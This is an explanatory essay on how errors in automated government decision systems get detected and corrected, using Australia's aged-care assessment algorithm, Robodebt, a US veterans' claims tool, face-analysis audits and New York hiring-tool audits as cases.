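Since November 2025, algorithms have determined how much help older Australians get to stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level under the Support at Home programme, and another sets their priority in the queue. The eight funding levels are worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last,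 someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

Assessors decide how to record what they see and hear, and they help prepare the support plan afterwards. But they are not allowed to replace the algorithm's result, even when they think it is clinically inappropriate. SocialMag (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months.

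The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised assessors an override in its early guidance but removed it before the tool went live, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, regards the system the government introduced as a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions (HelloCare, 2026).

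### The case for consistency

The department allows no override because it wants decisions to be consistent. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department describes funding as limited and standard assessments as a way to share it fairly. If assessors could change results, two equally frail people might get different amounts because a more generous assessor visited one of them. When money is short, giving one person more also leaves less for others. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

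This is a serious argument, but the algorithm treats people equally only if assessors record the same needs in the same way. If one assessor records that a man can dress himself and another would have recorded that he needs help, his funding will depend on which assessor he gets. The Ombudsman found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

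The questionnaire also combines 11 assessment tools, each with its own error rate. If each tool were right 97% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all 11 would be right for about 72% of people (0.97^11). Many small errors would leave the funding level unchanged, but an algorithm can be perfectly consistent and still base funding levels on unreliable answers.

It is also unclear how well the funding levels match people's needs. Ideally, the designers would have recorded what care people at each level of need received and whether it worked. The commentary in the Hindustan Times says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support each person would need. An algorithm built on these estimates can reproduce the experts' shared mistakes, even if it applies the estimates correctly.

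### Complaints and partial repairs

People asked for 989 reviews of the tool's decisions in about its first seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. Liao describes this as a nearly sixfold increase, but the monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to 141. Some of the increase may reflect publicity and the disruption of a new programme.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so it changed about 59% of these 224 decisions. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes leave 65 requests unexplained. As with appeals against American insurers, the 59% is weak evidence about the decisions that nobody challenged. It also doesn't show whether the original answers were wrong or the algorithm had misjudged correct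 ones.

The government began making repairs on 3 June 2026, when it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. This changed the rules for a whole category of applicants, so it could help people who had never complained.

Previously, an assessment locked once the assessor finalised it, even if she then noticed a mistake. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from 29 June a delegate, who reviews the assessment before the final decision, could return it for amendment. The assessor could then correct the answers and run the algorithm again. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround.

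Reopening an assessment allows an assessor to correct a factual error. Suppose an assessor forgot to record that a woman had fallen twice in the past month. The assessor can add the falls, and the algorithm may raise the woman's funding level. If the falls were already in the record but the algorithm gave them too little weight, the assessor has nothing in the assessment to correct.

Because of this limit, an assessor who thinks a result is too low may also be tempted to exaggerate the answers until the algorithm produces the level she wants. This would have the same effect as an override, but it would leave a false record of the person's health. An open override would at least show that the assessor disagreed with the algorithm's result.

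The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases, but Liao reports that the algorithm still determined the final funding. On 16 October 2026 the government announced a further review route, for exceptional circumstances, and expects to open it in January 2027.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produce results. He said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", Orange City Life reports. That finding challenges the department's stated reason for removing the override.

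Anderson's ten recommendations included changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its escalation process. Anderson had already doubted that such referrals were enough. He welcomed the October review route but still asked for changes to the law.

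The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

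His investigation supports the claim that nobody at the point of assessment can correct a wrong result, but it did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due for publication in the first half of 2027.

Only Parliament can give delegates the power that the Ombudsman wants. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed its result was wrong. In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

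### Does an override reduce errors?

The argument for allowing overrides is that a person who can see the applicant will notice when the algorithm is wrong and replace its result. For this to work, the person must both recognise wrong results and leave correct ones alone.

Let e be the share of the algorithm's results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that staff put right, and f the share of right results that staff spoil. The error rate after overrides is

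e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Overrides reduce errors only if c · e is greater than f · (1 − e), where e is the share of results that are wrong, c is the share of wrong results that staff correct, and f is the share of right results that they spoil. For example, a broad power might let staff override whenever they disagree, so that they correct 60% of wrong results but spoil 8% of right ones. A narrow power might limit them to clear cases, so that they correct only 30% of wrong results but spoil 1% of right ones. The table shows the errors in 1,000 assessments.

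| Errors by the algorithm alone | With a broad override | With a narrow override |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 45 |
| 100 | 112 | 79 |
| 300 | 176 | 217 |

The broad power makes a good algorithm's results worse, because most of the results staff could change are already correct. With a poor algorithm, it prevents far more errors than the narrow power does. Choosing between them therefore requires an estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong, and nobody has published one for the Australian tool. Until someone does, the Ombudsman's wording is a sensible choice, because letting staff replace only inappropriate results should discourage them from overriding the tool over small disagreements.

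The calculation counts all errors equally, but a ten-month wait harms someone with a fast-moving disease much more than a slightly generous package harms the budget. An override could be worthwhile even if it slightly raised the number of errors, provided it prevented the most harmful ones.

### Can people tell when the system is wrong?

Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When someone reported possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decided whether the county should investigate. The screener saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to.

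A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of these scores. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared screeners' decisions when the score was correct with their decisions when it was wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This was a study of real staff handling real calls, which makes it more persuasive than a laboratory exercise. However, the researchers judged each displayed score against the corrected score, not against what was best for the child. The screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score, but that doesn't mean they caught most wrong scores. They also had information of their own, including the caller's account, which may have helped them notice a score that didn't fit.

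Green was more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argued that the evidence shows people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, since they may defer to a wrong output or override a right one. He also argued that the policies give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it.

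A more recent experiment supports the concern about deference. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The result shows how much the errors doctors missed lowered their scores, but not what share of the errors they caught, and written cases give doctors less information than seeing a patient in person.

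These findings are compatible, because people seem more likely to catch an error when they have independent information that contradicts the output. An Australian assessor who has spent an hour in someone's home is better placed to catch one than an official who sees only the completed form. If so, the Ombudsman's proposed power would work best when the delegate must hear from the assessor before deciding.

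Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice and show evidence that its staff can oversee the system as proposed. Australia's department could test its staff's oversight cheaply by asking assessors to record the funding level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and having independent clinicians examine a random sample of the cases. This would give Parliament estimates of e, c and f before it decided how broad the override should be.

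Removing the override doesn't settle who is to blame when the tool is wrong. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, accused the department of missing the point by blaming human assessors for the tool's wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors can fairly be held responsible for the information they enter, but not for how it is weighed by an algorithm they aren't allowed to correct.

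### When overrides change the system

An override corrects one case. It helps correct the system only if somebody collects the overrides, studies them and can get the rule or model changed.

Suppose assessors using a similar tool complete 5,000 assessments a month and override 200. Ninety of the overrides are for people with Parkinson's disease, although only 150 of the applicants have it. An analyst reads the 90 files and finds that the questionnaire records what a person can do on the day of the visit, although the symptoms of Parkinson's can vary from hour to hour. If the department changes the question, the change also helps the 60 applicants with Parkinson's whose results nobody overrode.

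The analyst would need to know who made each override and why. If one assessor had made 80 of the 90, the cause might be that assessor's habits rather than the questionnaire. It would also be a mistake to feed the overrides straight back into the algorithm as correct answers, because that would train it on the staff's errors as well as their insights.

Forbidding overrides deprives an agency of this evidence. When an assessor thinks a result is wrong but cannot record that view, the official record shows only the algorithm's answer. The Ombudsman also criticised the Australian department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Reopened assessments could supply some of the missing evidence, because delegates can see both the original result and the revised one. The department could count how often an amended answer changes the funding level and identify which answers are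 responsible, though this would not reveal faults in the algorithm itself.

### What a purchase contract can take away

A deployer that buys its software may answer to the public for decisions it has no power to change. The contract may require the supplier to deliver a working product but let it charge extra for every alteration. It may also forbid the deployer to inspect or edit the code, which the supplier regards as a trade secret. If the software contains a wrong rule, the deployer has to ask the supplier to fix it, agree a price and wait its turn behind other customers.

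In the 2010s, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers using software from the company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The ratings could contribute to a dismissal, but SAS kept the details of its calculations secret. The district told teachers that it generally could not correct a wrong rating, because changing one teacher's information meant rerunning the analysis for the entire district. The district would have had to pay for the analysis again, and other teachers' ratings might have changed.

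The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed its claim of unfair procedure to proceed because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The parties settled later that year. The district had authority over dismissals and had always been free to give a score less weight, but it had no practical way to correct the scores it had chosen to rely on.

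Suppliers have legitimate reasons to restrict changes. A customer's edit could break the software or invalidate earlier safety tests, and maintaining a different version for each customer would be expensive. Deployers also have a legal reason to be cautious. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. A public office that has found a fault and knows how to fix it may therefore prefer to wait for the supplier.

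The deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for repair deadlines, access to records of the system's decisions, and control over settings such as income limits. It can also reserve the right to suspend the software without penalty. None of these terms would require the supplier to reveal its code, and they would leave the deployer with at least some authority at each level.

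### Regulators, courts and the power to stop

A person can stop a system without knowing how to repair it. In July 2024 the head of Australia's employment department paused the cancellation of job seekers' payments, which stopped the unlawful decisions even though the software was still faulty. Outside lawyers had raised the problem almost ten months earlier, in September 2023.

Whether stopping a system is safe depends on what happens to people while it is off. When the employment department paused cancellations, job seekers kept receiving their money. If the health department switched off the Integrated Assessment Tool without a replacement, new applicants would get no funding decision. The power to stop a system is therefore of little practical use to a deployer without a substitute, such as staff who can decide by hand.

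European law will give both providers and regulators duties to intervene once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. Under Article 79, a regulator that finds a risky system in breach can order similar steps. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse an output. A provider whose tool locked its result, as Australia's does, would probably struggle to comply with Article 14.

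Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to correct a system only when it breaches the Act. A system can meet the Act's requirements for data, documentation and testing but still refuse someone who qualifies, so a deployer that reports such an error may have to rely on its contract to get the software fixed.

A court can go further and strike down the rules behind a system. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled on South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$20) a month to adults with almost no income. The government accepted only online applications and automatically checked bank accounts and official databases for people whose income was too high. Even a one-off gift from a relative could count as income. The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants had challenged the regulations.

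The court found the online-only rule, the automated checks and the broad definition of income unlawful. It also rejected a ban on submitting new evidence on appeal. Because of the ban, appeals officers could reverse a decision but lacked the evidence that would justify doing so. An applicant whose brother had lent her money for a funeral could not submit a letter from him on appeal to prove that it was a loan.

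A ruling like this applies even to people who never appealed, which no override can do. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case, and the government must still write the new rules and change the software. The South African government applied for leave to appeal, which under the country's law normally suspends the order until the courts have dealt with the application. The automated checks could therefore continue even though a judge had found them unlawful.

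## Why those with authority act on feedback or leave it

Before anyone took it to court, South Africa's government had the power to change how it checked grant applicants' incomes, but it kept the checks and defended them. It had the authority to correct the error but lacked the willingness to use it. A director who knows about an error and could order the repair in one email, but doesn't, also has authority without willingness.

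### Reasons to leave an error alone

An organisation that knows about an error may leave it for several reasons:

- The error saves money. A benefit office that wrongly refuses people with back wages spends less on benefits.
- The repair costs money. The office has to change the software, reopen old files and pay arrears.
- Somebody will take the blame. The manager who approved the rule may also be the person who decides whether to admit that it was wrong.
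- A repair invites legal claims. If the office changes the rule for new claimants, those it refused earlier will ask for their money too.
- The organisation honestly doubts the signal. OpenAI could have held back its April 2025 update when testers said the model felt slightly off, but it trusted the good ratings from users.

Honest doubt that feedback is correct is a respectable reason not to act on it, but the other four reasons make that doubt easier to hold. An official who must find a million pounds if a complaint is right has a motive to believe it is wrong, and may sincerely believe so.

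### How Robodebt calculated debts

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later investigated both departments. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's findings.

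Under Australian law, a person's benefit each fortnight depended on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers declared, often for a whole year. Robodebt's software used income averaging, which meant it divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her actual income unless she proved otherwise.

Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Under an invented but typical rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging gives a different answer:

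- Income for the year: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- Average per fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Supposed cut in each benefit payment: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850
- Debt with the scheme's 10% penalty: A$5,850 × 1.1 = A$6,435

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but experts had long known that many people on benefits don't, the social security researcher Peter Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same rule, someone who earned A$1,000 in one fortnight out of ten and failed to report it would owe A$450, but her average of A$100 a fortnight would show no debt.

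The woman in the example could clear herself if she still had her payslips. But the scheme looked back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The scheme's designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

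### What officials knew at the start

The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme existed, when Social Services received advice that averaging did not accord with the law, the legal magazine LSJ reports. Human Services also had a 2014 analysis comparing averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, but there needs to be a good justification for using a method that rarely matches the manual calculation.

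Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January 2015. In response, Human Services removed the references to averaging from its ministerial brief but kept averaging in the plan. In the brief, it still told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the law would have to change. On 20 February he agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

Cabinet ministers approved the proposal they received in March, which said that no legislation was needed and that income would be assessed the same way as before. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. An honest fix at this stage would have meant asking Parliament to change people's past entitlements retrospectively, and the royal commission thought such a bill would have met strong opposition.

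In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 people involved did not respond. This was another warning, because the full scheme could then be expected to average the incomes of many people who had never seen a letter. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of Human Services, but a senior manager told them it would not go to her.

### Staff, claimants and the press

In 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a helpdesk and then her directors that the process could not find the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

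By then the press had run many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had written to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, to explain why averaging produced errors. By 27 January 2017 the scheme had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to its online version.

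Tudge acted on some of the complaints. He made the online system easier to use and had staff carry out a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. He kept the averaging and the demand that people disprove their debts. These features produced the savings, and Tudge believed Cabinet's decision bound him to keep them. The royal commission also found that he used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power.

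The two sides even argued over a statistic that did not measure accuracy. Human Services said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Many of the debts in the 80% came from averaging, so they were not evidence that averaging worked. The 20% counted people who received a letter but ended up with no debt, rather than people whose debts were wrong.

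### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that included whether the scheme was legal. Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The officials then obtained new advice from one of their own lawyers, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and gave the Ombudsman the new advice instead.

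When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said Human Services had since changed its plan to meet the objections. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, this was untrue. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report listed many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted another section on legality but removed it after Human Services objected.

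The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. The Commission referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

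The false assurances also misled people who had no part in giving them. Michael Keenan, who became minister for human services in December 2017, relied on the Ombudsman's report, and his department told him that the scheme's legal basis was sound. The royal commission still criticised him for failing to check. Unlike an official who hid the 2014 advice, Keenan had a mistaken belief that resulted from someone else's unwillingness to act.

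### Tribunal decisions that changed only single cases

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, including in a decision of 8 March 2017. If Human Services disagreed, it should have asked Social Services to consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. It did not, and instead recalculated the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income.

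These corrections fixed individual cases but left the system unchanged, as when the benefit office reversed fifty refusals and kept its rule. An appeal might have produced a ruling against the whole method, whereas by giving way the department lost only one debt at a time. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

In May 2018 a tribunal decision finally had a wider effect. Human Services referred it to Social Services, which sought advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The table shows what happened to that advice and the other main legal opinions.

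| Date | Adviser | View of averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers | May be inconsistent with the law | Human Services kept averaging but left it out of the Cabinet proposal |
| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer | Acceptable as a last resort | Officials used the advice to reassure the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz (draft) | Not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never obtained a final version |
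| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor (draft) | Could not prove the debt in the case at hand | Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

### Why lawsuits succeeded

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services first tried the method that had worked at the tribunal. It recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her application in February, and later tried to end the case by reducing the debt to zero. But her lawyers had challenged averaging itself, and the case led the department to seek the opinions of March and September. In November the government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not establish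 a debt.

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The practice had lasted more than four years, counting the manual version that began in July 2015. A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case, ministers agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. They also cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

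The lawsuits mostly repeated what officials had been hearing since 2014, but they succeeded because the government could no longer ignore the argument and keep the savings. It could refuse to answer a journalist or repay a single claimant, but a class action put the money from every debt calculated by averaging at risk. Litigation also depended on people who would keep suing after the department offered to drop their debts.

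### The disputed errors in veterans' claims

Robodebt officials had strong evidence against averaging from the beginning. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) faces a harder question over Automated Decision Support, a tool it introduced in December 2021. The tool gathers and summarises a veteran's medical records, and orders another examination if the evidence seems insufficient. Staff then decide the claim, unlike with the separate tool that grants survivors' claims without human involvement.

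KSL reports that the VA counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over that period the tool spread to more offices and medical conditions, and by April 2026 it handled up to 50,000 decisions a month. Staff in three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important details. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the increase to appeals, because it finds these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, and requests for a senior colleague to review a decision had quadrupled since 2020.

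The VA's explanation could account for most of the increase. If the error rate had not changed, four times as many reviews would raise the count from 66,000 errors to about 264,000, which is roughly three quarters of the rise. This is approximate because the two counts start a year apart. But more reviews alone would not explain why the share of decisions sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. The tool might be responsible, reviewers may have become stricter, or more veterans with good cases may have asked for a review.

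The VA also cites an accuracy rate of almost 94%, its best in two years, though below its target of 96%. This is better evidence than a count of appeals, because it comes from a sample of approvals as well as denials. However, the rate counts each medical condition separately. If errors were independent, only about 73% of claims covering five conditions would be entirely correct (0.94^5). Neither the rate nor the published error counts separate claims processed with the tool from those processed without it.

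A randomised trial could show whether the tool makes more errors than people do. For conditions the tool covers, the VA could randomly choose whether the tool or a person gathers the evidence for each claim. Reviewers who don't know which method was used would check every claim in the trial, whether or not the veteran appealed. If people make errors in 10% of claims and the tool in 13%, a trial with about 1,800 claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the tool handles that many claims in a few days.

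The VA could get a quicker but weaker answer from old records. The tool came into use for different conditions at different times, so analysts could check whether errors rose first for the conditions where it was used first. An agency that sincerely doubts a signal has good reason to make this comparison and publish it. If it has the records but never checks them, its doubt is less convincing.

### What public naming achieved

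Public comparison with competitors can make a company more willing to correct errors. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examines what happened after Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software. The audit measured errors by gender and skin type on a standard set of images and publicly named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii.

Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products in August 2018 and found that error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement. At least one product must therefore have been wrong about more than 30% of these women before the audit.

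Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. The companies' overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, respectively.

The comparison suggests that naming companies worked, but it wasn't an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which images the auditors used and could have concentrated on those. Still, three companies fixed the same published fault within seven months, which would be a considerable coincidence if naming had no effect.

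These companies had good reasons to act because their customers could switch to a competitor and better software made the product more valuable. Robodebt attracted far more bad publicity in early 2017, but the government had less reason to act because people on benefits could not take their claims to another government, and fixing the system would have eliminated the savings it had budgeted for.

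### When publishing an audit is not enough

New York City's law on hiring tools was meant to make publicity routine by requiring employers to publish annual bias audits. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

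The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

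Missing information can also hide a poor result. Suppose the same tool rejected another 20 women who had not stated their sex. The true selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or about 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67, but the published figure would still be 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools that appeared to pass could fail once people with missing information were counted.

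Gerchick and colleagues also found employers replacing the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and they know of no public archive kept by the city. Journalists therefore cannot easily check whether a tool has improved. They did not measure how many employers changed their tools because of an audit. But the Gender Shades audit pressured companies by giving comparable results for named competitors, and New York's audits often lack the information for such a comparison.

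### What a penalty has to outweigh

A fine or a court order changes the cost of leaving an error in place. Suppose a benefit office's wrong rule saves it £1 million and repairing the rule would cost £200,000. If a court later intervenes, the office will have to pay £3 million in arrears, compensation and costs. With a chance p of that happening, an office that thinks only about money will leave the rule alone if

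£1,000,000 − p × £3,000,000 > −£200,000

which is true whenever p is below 40%. If the chance is only 10%, the bill would have to exceed £12 million before the repair became the cheaper choice. Better detection and bigger penalties can therefore substitute for each other, but a large fine that nobody expects to pay will change little.

The calculation assumes that whoever makes the decision also bears the cost. In a public agency, taxpayers pay the fine, while the manager who admits the error may lose a promotion. A penalty can make her more reluctant to admit it, because the admission exposes her employer to a larger bill. Lower penalties for organisations that report and repair their own errors would reduce this problem. Personal consequences for concealment would also help, but they can come late. The anti-corruption findings on Robodebt came nine years or more after the conduct.

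### Rules fixed in advance

An organisation can also decide how it will respond to a warning before it knows who will be embarrassed. Several of the recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme are rules of this kind:

- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department must either have it finalised or record its reasons for not doing so.
- Staff must identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions and bring them to the attention of senior officials.
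- Proposals for new policies must include any legal advice on whether the law has to change.
- Officials must use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

The Clayton Utz draft arrived on 14 August 2018. Under the first rule, someone in Social Services would have had to make a written decision about it by mid-November. That person could still have decided to do nothing, but would have had to sign the decision. Such rules make it harder to leave an error uncorrected by never making a decision.

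The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since adopted the measures on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was cautious about how much any rule could achieve, because she thought the culture of the public service depends on the government of the day.

Companies that make such commitments voluntarily can also withdraw them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company does little for safety if a less careful competitor overtakes it.

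Competition is the main pressure a pledge to pause has to withstand, so a promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead applies when it is easiest to keep. Anthropic may still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so. A law or contract is harder to abandon because the organisation it binds can't change it without someone else's agreement.

### When resisting feedback is right

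Those with authority should be willing to act on feedback without giving way to everyone who complains. A claimant can sincerely misread the rules, and a refused borrower wants the loan whether or not he can repay it. An organised campaign can also make one objection look like hundreds. If a landlords' association gives its members a letter to copy and 400 of them send it, the letters show that many landlords are unhappy, but they contain only one argument.

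Accepting complaints without examining them can also increase the number of errors. Suppose an office has refused payments to 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Five hundred people complain, of whom 200 were wrongly refused. If the office pays all 500, it corrects 200 errors and makes 300 new ones, leaving 1,100 wrong decisions instead of 1,000. If it examines each complaint properly, 800 wrong decisions remain. Paying everyone who complains would also treat two people with identical incomes differently if only one complained because they were more confident or had a lawyer.

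Human Services defended averaging by saying that it used the method only when people had failed to supply better information. An agency can reasonably worry about people escaping debts by ignoring its letters, but an averaged figure is still a guess and doesn't prove that someone owes money. The department could have asked employers for the missing details, as its officers had done before Robodebt.

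An organisation that resists feedback in good faith can usually show it by asking someone independent to decide. Each time a tribunal member ruled against averaging, Human Services could have pressed for an appeal if it believed in its method. A ruling on appeal could have settled the question for everyone when far fewer people had received a debt.

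## Correcting an error before the harm builds up

Correcting a system prevents further wrong decisions but doesn't undo those it has already made. Robodebt's income averaging was already unlawful in 2015. By the time the government stopped relying on it in 2019, hundreds of thousands of people had received debts, and an earlier correction would have spared many of them.

### The four parts of a delay

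The correction delay, or the time an error lasts, has four parts:

1. Detecting lasts from the first wrong decision until someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Reporting lasts until the news reaches a party with the authority to act.
3. Deciding lasts until that party chooses to act.
4. Repairing lasts until the change takes effect.

If the system makes wrong decisions at a steady rate, their number is

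wrong decisions = wrong decisions per day × total delay in days

Suppose a benefit office's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 a day. Staff notice after 60 days. Their warning takes 30 days to reach the responsible manager, she takes 90 days to decide what to do, and the supplier takes 20 days to repair the software:

20 × (60 + 30 + 90 + 20) = 20 × 200 = 4,000

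A day saved in any of the four parts prevents 20 wrong decisions, so the office should start with whichever part is easiest to shorten. Halving the manager's 90 days would prevent 900 wrong decisions, while making the repair instant would prevent only 400.

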